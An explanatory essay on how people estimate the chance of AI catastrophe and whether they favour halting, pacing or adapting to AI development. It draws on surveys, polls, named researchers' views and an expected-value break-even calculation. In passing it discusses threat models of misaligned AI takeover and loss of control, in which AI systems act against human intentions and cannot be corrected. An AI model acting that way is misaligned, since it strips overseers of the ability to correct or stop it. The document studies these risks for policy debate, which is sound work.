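# Estimating a high risk of AI catastrophe while favouring adaptation over prevention

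## Risk estimates, prevention and adaptation: what the terms mean

Researchers, company heads and policy specialists disagree about how likely advanced artificial intelligence (AI) is to cause a catastrophe and what to do about that risk. Their views on the two questions are less closely linked than one might expect. Many people who put the chance of catastrophe at 10 per cent or more still want developers to keep building more capable systems and the rest of society to prepare for the consequences.

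Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 15 per cent but opposes a halt, meaning a stop to all development beyond some level of capability, can seem inconsistent. It is hard to judge whether she is until she has said what the 15 per cent is a probability of and what she wants instead of a halt. If she means the death of everyone, her figure implies 1.2 billion expected deaths among the roughly eight billion people alive. Few people would let an engineer open a power station on those odds, however cheap the electricity. Some people who hold both opinions may well not believe their own number, or not have thought about what follows from it.

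### What a risk estimate has to specify

A catastrophic-risk estimate, often called a P(doom), is a stated probability that AI causes a catastrophe. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of AI dangers, says that "doom" generally covers human extinction, the permanent disempowerment of humanity or the collapse of civilisation. It adds that the exact scenarios vary and that there is no standard method for calculating the probability. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) requires anyone who uses such a probability to specify the event, the setting in which the AI operates, the time span, and the evidence and assumptions behind the figure.

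Estimates of existential risk from AI depend on which outcomes and causes they cover. An existential catastrophe is either human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's power over its future, and the second can happen without the first, since AI systems might take control and leave people alive. The philosopher Will MacAskill, whom the blog post *against if anyone builds it everyone dies* quotes with approval, gives odds of 2.6 per cent that misaligned AI (AI with goals its makers did not intend) kills or disempowers everyone. He gives maybe 8 per cent to extinction or permanent disempowerment through other uses of AI in the near future. The smaller number concerns loss of control, in which AI systems act against human intentions and people cannot correct or stop them. The larger one includes misuse, which is harm that people deliberately cause with the help of AI. MacAskill's estimate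 is therefore above 10 per cent if a pollster asks about all these risks together, but not if the question covers only misaligned AI.

Other definitions change the estimate further. The survey behind the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) counted as a catastrophe any event in which AI causes at least 10 million deaths, a threshold below 1 per cent of the world's population. Some people also include gradual disempowerment, a slow loss of human influence as institutions come to depend on AI instead of people. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that people could permanently lose meaningful agency in this way without a civilisation-scale catastrophe. Someone who counts that outcome will report a higher figure than someone who is picturing an engineered plague, though the two may agree about how likely each outcome is.

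Then there is the period. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a paper on how fast to develop AI, treats catastrophe as a hazard: the chance per month that it happens now, given that it has not happened yet. Hazards add up over time, and a cumulative hazard of H gives a probability of 1 − e^(−H). At 0.01 a month the total after a year is 0.12, which makes the probability of catastrophe within the year about 11 per cent. Run the same hazard for ten years and the probability is about 70 per cent. Going the other way, 15 per cent corresponds to a cumulative hazard of about 0.16. Spread evenly over the next ten years, that is roughly 0.0014 a month; spread evenly to the end of the century, it is roughly 0.0002. So two people who both say "15 per cent" can differ by a factor of seven about how dangerous the coming month is. (Real hazards would not be even. In the paper's model danger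 rises with capability, and it also builds up for as long as a model stays in use.)

The conditions cause the most trouble. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), a paper on extinction risk and economic growth, builds the estimate out of four component probabilities:

p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

Here p₁ is the probability that transformative AI arrives, and p₂ is the probability that it then takes over. p₃ and p₄ cover takeovers that go badly because the AI is not well aligned with human interests or does not accept correction. In this scheme, a takeover by an AI that is well aligned and accepts correction is a good outcome, though not everyone would agree.

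Suppose one person uses the illustrative values 0.8, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, which give a total of 14.8 per cent. A second person agrees about everything except p₁, which she sets at 0.2 because she expects governments to ban the technology. Her total is 3.7 per cent. The two agree on how dangerous transformative AI is, so it would be odd to cite her lower number as a reason not to ban it.

Precautions raise the same difficulty. An all-things-considered estimate already allows for the safety work and regulation that the person expects. She might say 15 per cent on that basis, and 50 per cent if nobody made any effort at all. Neither figure measures how much risk a halt would remove, which is the difference between two conditional estimates: the probability of catastrophe if development continues with the precautions she expects, and the probability if governments attempt a halt, including the remaining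 danger from people who evade it. That difference is relevant to policy, and it cannot be worked out from a single P(doom).

### Where prevention ends and adaptation begins

The other half of the person's view is her preferred policy. The terms for describing it come mostly from *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024). The paper breaks the route from an AI system to its harmful effects into five steps. Its running example is spear phishing, in which a criminal sends a deceptive email tailored to its recipient to gain access to an organisation's systems.

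1. Development: a company builds a general-purpose model that can, among much else, write convincing emails.
2. Diffusion: the model becomes available to users, criminals among them.
3. Use: a cybercriminal has the model turn out spear-phishing messages automatically.
4. Initial harm: somebody at an arms manufacturer falls for one, and the criminal gains access to sensitive files.
5. Impact: the criminal sells the files to a foreign state, which copies a weapon or learns how to exploit its weaknesses, and more people die as a result.

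The word "use" has to cover accidents as well as crimes, and it is a little too narrow. Bernardi and colleagues concede that some cases of loss of control may have no user, so "operation" would be the more general term.

Prevention means influencing the development and diffusion of AI: which capabilities developers create, how safely they build them and who can use them. Bernardi and colleagues call this capability modification. A company might decline to build a system with some dangerous ability, or train its models to refuse harmful requests. It might keep a model on its own servers, where it can cut off customers who break the rules, instead of publishing an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Governments can pursue non-proliferation, which means keeping a dangerous capability out of most hands by restricting chips, model weights or access.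 A halt is the strongest form of prevention, but a person can oppose a halt while supporting all the other measures.

Adaptation takes AI capabilities and their spread as given and reduces the harm through changes elsewhere in society. Bernardi and colleagues classify adaptive measures by the step in the causal chain that each one comes before.

Avoidance makes the harmful use harder or less worthwhile. In the spear-phishing case, the arms manufacturer could make its employees' names and contact details difficult to find. Criminal penalties also count as avoidance because, although courts impose them after the event, the threat of them deters would-be offenders.

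Defence means assuming the emails will be sent and trying to stop them from succeeding. The company can train its staff to recognise phishing, install tools that flag suspicious messages, and limit the most sensitive files to a few people, who must get a colleague's approval to open them.

Remedy means limiting the harm once the thief has got in. False documents planted on the company's servers could mislead whoever buys the stolen files. The government could also discourage employees with relevant know-how from going to work for the foreign state, since stolen documents are often of limited use without people who understand them. For ordinary financial scams, *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, a plain-language companion to the paper, suggests insurance or compensation for the victims.

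Climate policy has a similar distinction. Mitigation addresses the source of the problem by reducing net carbon dioxide emissions. *AR6 SYR Annex I*, the glossary of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, defines adaptation in human systems as adjustment to the actual or expected climate and its effects, to moderate harm or exploit opportunities. Standard examples are building flood defences and changing crops. Bernardi and colleagues cite an estimate from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development that 27 per cent of climate finance goes to adaptation.

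They use the parallel to argue for both prevention and adaptation. They end their paper by warning that it might be read as a call to neglect capability modification, which they still regard as "a crucially important component of risk management". Anyone who cites it to support adaptation *in place of* prevention has therefore misread it. The comparison is also limited, because most climate damage builds up over decades, which leaves time to raise a sea wall. Whether AI will leave comparable time is a large part of the dispute between those who want a halt and those who don't.

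The related term "resilience" causes some confusion because sources divide it up differently. Bernardi and colleagues define it as the capacity to adapt, meaning the ability to repeatedly identify risks, work out responses, put them in place and check whether they help. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) groups resilience measures by whether they help society resist a shock, absorb it, recover from it or adapt afterwards. Here "adapt" covers only changes that make society less vulnerable to future shocks, so much of what Bernardi and colleagues call adaptation falls under the report's other headings. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) uses a third division, into short-term coping, longer-term adjustment and outright transformation of institutions. The broad senses of both terms are the most useful for the argument over a halt. Resilience is a society's capacity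 to withstand, recover from and adapt to harm, and adaptation is any change outside the AI itself that reduces the damage.

### Cases near the boundary

Even the standard examples don't all fit neatly into one category. Bernardi and colleagues mention the airbag as an invention that helped society adapt to car crashes, but an airbag is part of the car. If the car stands for the AI system, the airbag looks more like a safeguard that the manufacturer builds in. The same problem comes up with three measures that matter much more to the debate.

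Alignment research, the attempt to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend, is prevention on the definitions above, because it changes how safely developers build the system. But Bernardi and colleagues also discuss a scenario in which companies, governments and armies gradually hand their decisions to AI, and there they list, under defence, heavy investment in making AI systems act in accordance with human wishes even where humans cannot supervise them. In that scenario the "use" is growing reliance on AI and the "initial harm" is a mass of high-stakes decisions made without effective human oversight, so making AI trustworthy does intervene late in the chain. Still, it does so by altering the AI, which adaptation takes as given. It seems better to call alignment research prevention throughout. Otherwise nearly everyone who opposes a halt becomes a supporter of adaptation by definition,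 including an engineer who works only on training methods and has never considered how society could withstand harm from AI. A law that requires a person to approve any nuclear launch, by contrast, is adaptation, because it changes the institution and leaves the model alone.

Staged release, in which a developer makes a system available to gradually wider groups, is hard to classify for a different reason. Bernardi and colleagues class it as an intervention on diffusion, which makes it prevention, but they recommend it because it gives society more time to adapt. It might lengthen what the policy researcher Helen Toner calls the "adaptation buffer", the time between foreseeing a dangerous capability and its becoming widely available. The classification and the recommendation are consistent if measures are classified by what they act on rather than by their purpose. If a company gives a model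 that finds software flaws to the maintainers of that software a few months before anybody else, the delay is prevention and the repairs the maintainers make in those months are adaptation.

A temporary slowdown works the same way on a larger scale. A slowdown, or pacing, is a deliberate reduction in the speed at which companies develop frontier models (the most capable models at a given time), without a permanent stop. According to the Future of Life Institute's *85 seconds to disaster, while AI CEOs play chicken*, the head of Google DeepMind, Demis Hassabis, expressed support at the World Economic Forum in Davos for a pause on advanced AI development to let regulation and society catch up, if other countries and companies would pause too. Such a pause would be a preventive measure that gives society time to adapt. His conditional support puts him between those who advocate a halt and those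 who would leave the pace alone.

Whether a pause is a slowdown or a halt depends on what would end it. A six-month pause is a slowdown, but a pause until someone proves that superhuman AI is safe could last for ever, which would make it a halt. Some people would slow down only after a warning shot, a serious but survivable AI incident that reveals a larger danger. Supporters of any of these policies could truthfully tell a pollster that they favour "slowing down AI".

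### Halting, building with safeguards, and relying on society

These terms help describe the views of the person with the 15 per cent estimate more precisely than a choice between building AI and stopping it. People who favour building it do not all rely on the same thing to keep people safe.

Advocates of a halt hold that nobody should develop AI beyond some level, at least until conditions are very different. The best-known are Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The post *against if anyone builds it everyone dies*, which disagrees with them, sums up their strategy as "ban or bust", since they regard universal death as close to guaranteed if the technology arrives. Nobody accuses them of favouring a policy that is inconsistent with their risk estimate. But a person can also want a halt when she puts the risk at 15 per cent, or at 5, if she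 thinks that the benefits of building AI do not justify even that.

Another position is to let development continue and rely on technical safeguards to keep it safe, such as alignment research, refusal training, monitoring, secure storage of model weights and restricted access. This is a form of prevention that stops short of a halt. Many who reject a halt rely mainly on it, and their critics tend to overlook this when they describe the alternative to a halt as hoping that society will cope. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) observes that AI safety discourse has concentrated "almost entirely on prevention and alignment". Bernardi and colleagues likewise find that efforts against the risks of more advanced systems go predominantly into capability modification, whereas a large part of the work on more modest systems is adaptation. Both observations suggest that people rely mainly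 on prevention for advanced systems, but they describe where discussion and effort go, which is only indirect evidence of what individuals believe.

The remaining position is to build and rely on society to adapt. Its supporters expect dangerous capabilities to arrive and spread more or less whatever developers do, so they put their effort into avoidance, defence and remedy. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* makes this kind of case for resilience. It argues that slowing development is politically contentious and alignment remains technically uncertain, while resilience measures are highly tractable. One of its proposals is to prepare society for the damage authorities would cause if they had to shut down critical infrastructure to contain an AI system. Measures like that are plausibly tractable, but this does not show that they would be enough, and a measure can be easy to carry out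 because it does not address the hardest part of the problem. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) is more guarded. It calls incident response and resilience necessary, particularly when prevention is difficult, but adds that it is hard to prepare for unknown future incidents.

Most people combine these approaches, and how strongly an objection applies to their view depends on how much they rely on each. Suppose the person with the 15 per cent estimate is counting on alignment research, and the 15 per cent is mainly her probability that it fails. The objection that nobody knows how to align a superhuman system applies to her view, but the objection that nobody can adapt to being dead barely does, because she was never relying on adaptation. The reverse is true of someone who has given up on controlling development and relies on better defences.

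A last error is to infer from group averages that individuals hold both views. If fifty researchers in a group of a hundred give a 30 per cent chance of catastrophe and favour a halt, while the other fifty give zero and oppose one, the average estimate is 15 per cent and half the group opposes a halt, but nobody both estimates a high risk and opposes a halt. To find people who do, a survey has to ask each respondent both questions and report the answers jointly. The Institute for Security and Technology came close when it compared national security professionals' estimates of catastrophe with the threshold they would accept for continuing to pursue American leadership in AI, though giving up on leadership is different from a halt.

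The gap is between two views held by the same person. She assigns a probability of at least 10 per cent to an existential catastrophe from AI over a stated period, assuming that development continues with the precautions she expects. She also prefers continued development with adaptation to a halt. If she decides by expected value, these views are inconsistent only when her estimate is higher than her break-even risk, which is the probability of catastrophe at which continuing development and halting it have equal expected value for her.

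## What people estimate and what they favour

Existing surveys show that many AI researchers put the risk of catastrophe at 10 per cent or more but are far from wanting a halt. It is hard to tell from these surveys what those researchers want instead, because most report risk estimates and policy views as separate averages.

### AI researchers

AI Impacts, a research group, has run four surveys since 2016 of researchers who publish at leading AI venues. It collected answers to the latest survey in December 2024 but published them only in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press account, AI Impacts sent emails to 19,874 addresses for people who had published in 2023 at one of five conferences or in one journal. It received 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10 per cent, and kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake.

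The researchers estimated the chance that future AI advances cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. The median answer was 10 per cent, up from 5 per cent in 2023. The change is probably smaller than it looks. The mean rose only from 16.2 to 18.3 per cent, and because people tend to give round numbers, the median can double when a modest share of respondents move from 5 to 10 per cent. Across three versions of the question, 51 per cent of researchers gave at least 10 per cent, and 26 per cent gave at least 25 per cent.

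AI Impacts also asked respondents which global pace of AI development over the next five years would make them most optimistic. Of those who answered, 34 per cent chose a faster pace, 29 per cent the current pace and 34 per cent a slower pace. The slower group included those who chose "much slower", whose share of respondents had risen from 5 to 9 per cent.

One can calculate the minimum overlap without knowing who gave which pair of answers. Of every 100 respondents, 51 put the risk at 10 per cent or more and 63 prefer the current pace or a faster one. These add up to 114, so at least 14 people must have done both. AI Impacts did not offer a halt as an answer, but anyone who wanted one would presumably have picked "much slower". Since 88 of the 100 chose one of the other paces, at least 39 combined a high estimate with a milder preference, so the gap exists within individuals and is common.

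This minimum applies only to a loose version of the gap, though. The pace that would make a researcher most optimistic is not quite the same as the policy she would vote for. The risk question had no end date and left respondents to decide what precautions to assume. The calculation also works only if the same people, or random subsets of them, answered both questions. Finally, respondents who don't want a slower pace are not necessarily relying on society to cope. Of all respondents, 72 per cent wanted more AI safety research, so by the same arithmetic at least 35 per cent wanted more of it without wanting a slower pace, which in this debate means favouring prevention short of a halt.

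The 2023 round is one of the few that report two answers from the same people. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* covers 2,778 researchers, 68 per cent of whom thought good outcomes from high-level machine intelligence more likely than bad ones. Of these optimists, 48 per cent still gave at least a 5 per cent chance of extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction. About a third of all respondents were therefore optimistic on balance but saw at least that much risk, which shows that people commonly hold both hope and serious fear. The threshold here is 5 per cent instead of 10, and the answers are expectations rather than policy preferences.

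Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, came closer to asking about policy. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had written machine-learning papers, and got 111 responses. Despite the title, he collected no probabilities. Participants rated their agreement with nine statements on a five-point scale. They also chose one of four positions on when to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Field defined as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. The options were never; "eventually, but not soon"; soon, but not as fast as possible; and as fast as possible.

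Field reports that the link between when people wanted AGI and how serious they considered the risk was among the strongest in his data. People who wanted AGI soon leaned towards agreeing that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", with an average rating of 3.4 out of 5, while those who would never build it averaged 1.8. So researchers generally take their own view of the danger into account when they say how fast to go.

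AI safety researchers are the most interesting exception to this correlation. They firmly rejected the statement that people generally overstate catastrophic risks (average rating 1.57), but most of them chose "eventually, but not soon" over "never". That position fits a slowdown or a long but temporary pause, but not a permanent halt. They made up only 9 per cent of the sample, about ten people, and many had come through the same fellowship as Field.

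People who express concern about a risk do not necessarily give it a high estimate. In his other results, 77 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43 per cent agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth of the sample agreed with both.

A small, more recent survey had similar results. The news site Cybernews questioned 103 researchers between 1 and 9 October 2026. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 64 per cent found it very or somewhat plausible that a self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. Yet 48.5 per cent expected AI to have a good long-term effect on humanity. Nearly 40 per cent wanted companies to slow the development of the most advanced systems. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems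 and catastrophic risk*, describes a survey in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping development. This may be the same survey with two answers added together, in which case most of that group wanted development slowed rather than stopped.

### Safety specialists and forecasters

People who work on existential risk for a living give much higher numbers. In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, an invitation-only meeting, asked attendees for the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 who let the organisers publish their answers, the median was 25 per cent and the mean 34. Answers ranged from 5 to 95 per cent, and nine people gave 70 or more. The lower quartile was 14 per cent, so at least three quarters of these answers were above 10 per cent.

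The organisers then asked where the field should put more or fewer resources, on a scale from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more). AI-enabled human takeover, such as a permanent authoritarian state, scored highest, at +0.78, and 43 of the 59 respondents wanted more resources put into addressing it. Takeover by misaligned AI scored −0.14. When respondents picked up to three sub-fields that most needed significantly more money or people, they most often chose advocacy, policy and governance, corporate advocacy, and relations between China and the United States. Technical safety research came tenth out of fourteen, with 15 per cent.

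The −0.14 reflects respondents' views on the next unit of effort, not how much they fear losing control of AI. A person can think a danger is enormous but already better staffed than others. Respondents also seem to have understood the question differently, with some dividing a fixed budget and others voting to expand everything. Those who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards more work on misaligned AI, while those who expected it later leaned towards less.

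The gap is hard to judge because the list had no entry for a halt or a slowdown. One respondent complained about this and said that a pause deserved the highest rating. "Advocacy" might mean campaigning for a ban or for milder rules. Attendees' memos proposed crisis plans, exercises for life after AGI, and what they called resilience infrastructure, so people with high estimates take adaptation seriously. But they proposed it alongside stronger oversight of AI companies, and nothing in the results suggests that they meant it as a substitute.

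Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked more precise questions of its standing panel of AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters" (people with strong forecasting records). Its paper *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) defines a global catastrophe as the death of more than 10 per cent of the people alive at the start of a five-year period. Panel members estimated the chance of AI causing such a catastrophe under two scenarios. In the slow one, AI by 2030 is no more than a capable assistant. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

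| Median expert: chance of an AI-related catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Whether the median expert counts as having a high estimate therefore depends on which scenario she thinks is the real one. The outcome also differs from those above, because a catastrophe that killed one person in ten would leave more than seven billion survivors.

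The 8-point difference between the two worlds in 2100 may not show what a slowdown could achieve. Progress might be slow because governments held it back or because AI proved hard to improve, and the remaining danger could differ between those two cases. Forecasters on both sides did write that faster progress raises the risk because it leaves policy and society less time to adapt. But the panel's published highlights don't include anyone's preferred policy. The median expert gave a 50 per cent chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict an AI release on safety grounds by 2030, but that forecast doesn't show whether the expert favoured such a restriction.

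### The public

American polls find a wide but vaguely defined version of the gap. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports a YouGov poll of 2,051 adults from 16 to 18 September 2026, which asked about both danger and policy. Most respondents worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. Very few wanted development to stop, and more wanted it slowed. The minimum-overlap argument applies here too. If a little over half of the respondents worry and, say, one in ten wants a stop, then at least four in ten worry but do not want a stop. But worrying about harm to people is different from estimating a 10 per cent chance of existential catastrophe, and some respondents might have been thinking of smaller dangers, such as driverless cars.

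An Associated Press-NORC Center poll published in early October asked adults about the present pace of AI development. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that 64 per cent call it too fast, 27 per cent about right and 8 per cent too slow. Supporters of a halt and supporters of a slowdown could both answer "too fast". About eight in ten adults think it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

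The survey result that sounds most like an estimate of catastrophic risk comes from an October 2025 YouGov poll for Yahoo News, reported in SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). Asked how likely AI was to destroy humanity, 53 per cent of 1,770 American adults answered "somewhat" or "very" likely. Taken literally, this means over half the country puts the risk far above 10 per cent. There is some reason to doubt that they meant it as a probability. In the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, members of the public gave only a 35 per cent chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050, and nobody should think AI more likely to destroy humanity than to kill fifty people. The samples differ and the Yahoo question had no deadline, which may explain part of the discrepancy, but I suspect (as most pollsters would)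 that people who answer "somewhat likely" are expressing unease more than estimating a probability.

### Who answers, and what the question asks

Who is sampled can affect estimates of AI risk more than what those people know. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the organisers of a public event on AI risk at Harvard asked their audience, before it began, a question almost identical to the one AI Impacts used. The median answer fell in the band from 40 to 60 per cent, compared with a median of 5 per cent among the researchers surveyed in 2023. Selection may explain some of the difference, since the audience had chosen to spend an evening on the subject. But the organisers also added a remark about "unimpeded" AI advances, offered bands instead of free numbers, and asked more than two years later, so it is impossible to tell how much selection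 contributed.

The same problem is worse for the Summit on Existential Security, since few people make a career of preventing a disaster they think will not happen. Critics added that the organisers had invited mostly people from one school of thought and had circulated memos arguing for some of the priorities that then did well. The organisers replied that many attendees had probably answered before reading the memos. Either way, the 25 per cent median is the estimate of a profession's committed members and should not be presented as that of "experts" in general.

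It is hard to tell which way participation bias skews the AI Impacts survey. Field suspects that people already interested in safety are more likely to answer such surveys. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) raises the possibility that surveys attract researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential. Both could be true, since people who expect AI to become very powerful have more reason for both hope and fear. AI Impacts checked for participation bias in 2023 and found that most groups responded at similar rates, but this doesn't rule out that the more worried people within each group were more likely to respond. Its 2024 sample probably underrepresents the leading AI companies, which publish less than they used to at the venues the survey draws on.

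Estimates also depend on the wording of the question. In the 2023 survey, the share of researchers who gave at least a 10 per cent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction ranged from 38 to 51 per cent depending on the phrasing. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* sets out the objection that asking about extinction at all promotes the idea of AI as an existential threat. The survey's lead researcher responds in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that people have underrated the method's robustness because they misunderstand it. Asking probably does raise the numbers somewhat, but one can't find out what probability people would give without asking for it.

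Answers to an open-ended survey question give the objection some support. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam analysed 3,718 researchers' answers to "What worries you most about AI?" Only about 3 per cent named existential risk, fewer than named malicious use, misinformation, jobs and some other worries. She takes this as a corrective to talk of extinction, and it is one if the claim is that researchers worry about extinction a great deal. But the question asked only for each person's top worry, and someone can think extinction 10 per cent likely by 2100 while worrying more about the fake videos already circulating. Her result suggests that many people who gave high estimates in the AI Impacts data do not have them much in mind, and they may have no considered view on a halt.

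Estimates vary even more with how bad an event has to be to count as a catastrophe. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that in late 2025, 272 experts judged 18 of 24 AI risks to have more than a 10 per cent chance each of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 under business as usual. Examples of "catastrophic" were more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial loss. If the risks were independent, the chance of at least one such outcome would be at least 85 per cent. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts, with the same $100 billion and a threshold of only 50 deaths, gave at most a one-in-four chance by 2031. The two panels answered similar questions within about a year of each other, and differences in definition don't explain the whole gap between their estimates.

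People then drop the definitions when they repeat these numbers. On TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours a ban, described the AI Impacts median as roughly a 10 per cent chance that AI "kills us all" if development continues. The researchers had estimated the chance of extinction *or* severe disempowerment, and the question did not include the condition that development continues. Scher's version makes the gap between what the researchers estimate and what they favour look wider than the data show.

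Averages also leave out people who won't give a number. The newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the risk of extinction or a comparable loss of human control before 2050. Three mathematics professors at Chalmers put it at 60 to 80 per cent, while others thought it was low. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* mentions a third group, who said nobody knows enough to make an estimate. People in this group may still have firm opinions on whether to build the technology.

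### Named people

With individuals, one can at least be sure that the same person holds both the estimate and the policy view. The best-documented cases date from September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He had worked there and at OpenAI on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. In a post quoted in the Los Angeles Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026), he wrote that those who build AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the decade ends. According to Eastern Eye's summary, he argues that the companies understand the possible consequences but believe they must keep racing because a rival might get there first. If so, the gap between estimate and policy exists among the companies' own staff. But this is one man's account of what his colleagues think, and "could" covers anything from a remote chance to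 an even one.

The next day Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that he saw a probability above 10 per cent that AI would kill everyone within ten years. He also said that the company was "not clearly on track" to solve alignment for superintelligence. The Los Angeles Times article's summary merges the two men's statements into a greater than 10 per cent chance of extinction "this decade". This shortens Hubinger's ten years to about four, which more than doubles the annual risk his figure implies.

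The table lists their views alongside those of other people who often come up in this argument. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026) reports Geoffrey Hinton's figure and Eliezer Yudkowsky's refusal to give one. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. The Business Times' *If AI has a one-in-five chance of destroying us* describes the essay in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for industry and government to pace frontier development.

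| Person | Estimate | Outcome | Period | Conditions | Preferred policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10%, "not unreasonable" (2026) | AI kills all humans | Ten years | None stated | A ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public supports it (a statement he signed in 2025) |
| Evan Hubinger | More than 10% (2026) | AI kills all humans | Ten years | None stated | Works on alignment at a company that continues to build, which is conduct and not a stated policy |
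| Dario Amodei | 25% (2025) | Things go "really, really badly" | None stated | None stated | Pacing by industry and government |
| Paul Christiano | 22% (2023); "meaningful risk" (2026) | AI takeover (2023); irreversible loss of control (2026) | None stated (2023); very near term (2026) | None stated | Commitments by developers to pause when safeguards fall short, backed by regulation (2023) |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | Declines to give a percentage; regards it as near certain | Everyone dies | None stated | Someone builds superhuman AI with present methods | A halt, enforced by air strikes on data centres if necessary |
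| Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan | Decline to reason from such numbers | – | – | – | Resilience over non-proliferation |
| Jacob Coxon | "Could"; no number | AI kills everyone | By the end of the decade | None stated | Opposes the race to self-improving superintelligence |

Hinton had earlier given a 10 to 20 per cent chance that AI ends humanity within 30 years. His newer figure is at the bottom of that range, which could suggest that he is less worried, but it covers a third of the time. If the yearly risk is constant over each period, the newer figure implies a yearly risk 1.4 to 3 times as high as before.

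Christiano's estimates differ enough by outcome that critics and supporters of a halt can each find one to quote. In 2023, he gave a 22 per cent chance of AI takeover and a 46 per cent chance that humanity would somehow irreversibly damage its future within ten years of building powerful AI.

Amodei and Christiano are the clearest examples of the gap. Both put the risk well above 10 per cent but favour something short of a halt. Hubinger probably belongs with them, though someone who works for an AI company may still want a treaty to stop it. Hinton does not belong with them, because he supports a ban that lasts until experts agree on safety, which is in effect a halt.

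Nobody in the table combines a high estimate with a preference for adaptation over prevention. Amodei wants to control the pace of AI development and Christiano wanted developers to bind themselves, both of which act on development itself. The people who put adaptation first, the Princeton computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan, reject the estimates. They argued in 2024 that governments should not base policy on forecasters' figures, because there is no comparable class of past events or established theory from which to derive the probability of human extinction from AI. Seven rows chosen for their prominence can't show that the combination is rare in general, but they suggest that people who give a high estimate and reject a halt usually favour some milder form of prevention.

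The conditions attached to an estimate can also change which policy it supports. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports that Marcus Williams of OpenAI put the risk of extinction within three years at 70 per cent, assuming no regulation or coordinated slowdown. He could oppose a halt without contradicting his estimate if he thought regulation would remove most of the risk.

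Palisade Research, a non-profit, has published interviews with twelve current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. It acknowledges that it found them through its own contacts and that safety teams are over-represented. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts the chance of extinction at 10 per cent or more, which he considers absurdly high. He says he would leave if he did not believe that his work directly reduced the risk. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compares the odds to a coin toss. He thinks that the companies exaggerate how much they are trapped by one another, and that any of them could stop.

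## When accepting the risk has the higher expected value

Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 15 per cent can consistently prefer building AI to halting it if she thinks a good future with AI would be sufficiently better than a future without it. How much better it must be is easy to calculate, but whether any future could be that much better is much harder to judge. Calculations of the risk worth taking range from about 1 per cent to well over 90 per cent.

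### The break-even risk

Let the future under a halt have a value of 1 and a catastrophe a value of 0, and call the value of a good future with advanced AI B. If B is 1.25, the good AI future is a quarter better than the halted one. Building AI carries a risk p of catastrophe, so its expected value is (1 − p)B. A halt has risks of its own, such as nuclear war, an engineered pandemic, or a rival who builds the AI anyway. If these add up to a probability h, the expected value of a halt is 1 − h. Building comes out ahead when (1 − p)B is greater than 1 − h, which is the same as

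p < 1 − (1 − h)/B

The right-hand side is her break-even risk. With B at 1.25 and no background risk, it is 20 per cent. A background risk of 5 per cent raises it to 24 per cent, because a halt then reduces the risk by less. If the good AI future is twice as good as the halted one and there is no background risk, she should accept any risk up to 50 per cent.

One can also start from the estimate and work out how good the AI future has to be. With no background risk, B must be at least 1.11 for an estimate of 10 per cent, 1.18 for 15 per cent and 1.33 for Dario Amodei's 25 per cent. B measures only what more advanced AI would add to the halted future, which already includes economic growth, ordinary medical research and every AI system that exists when the halt begins. These thresholds may therefore be harder to meet than they look to someone who expects AI to cure most diseases.

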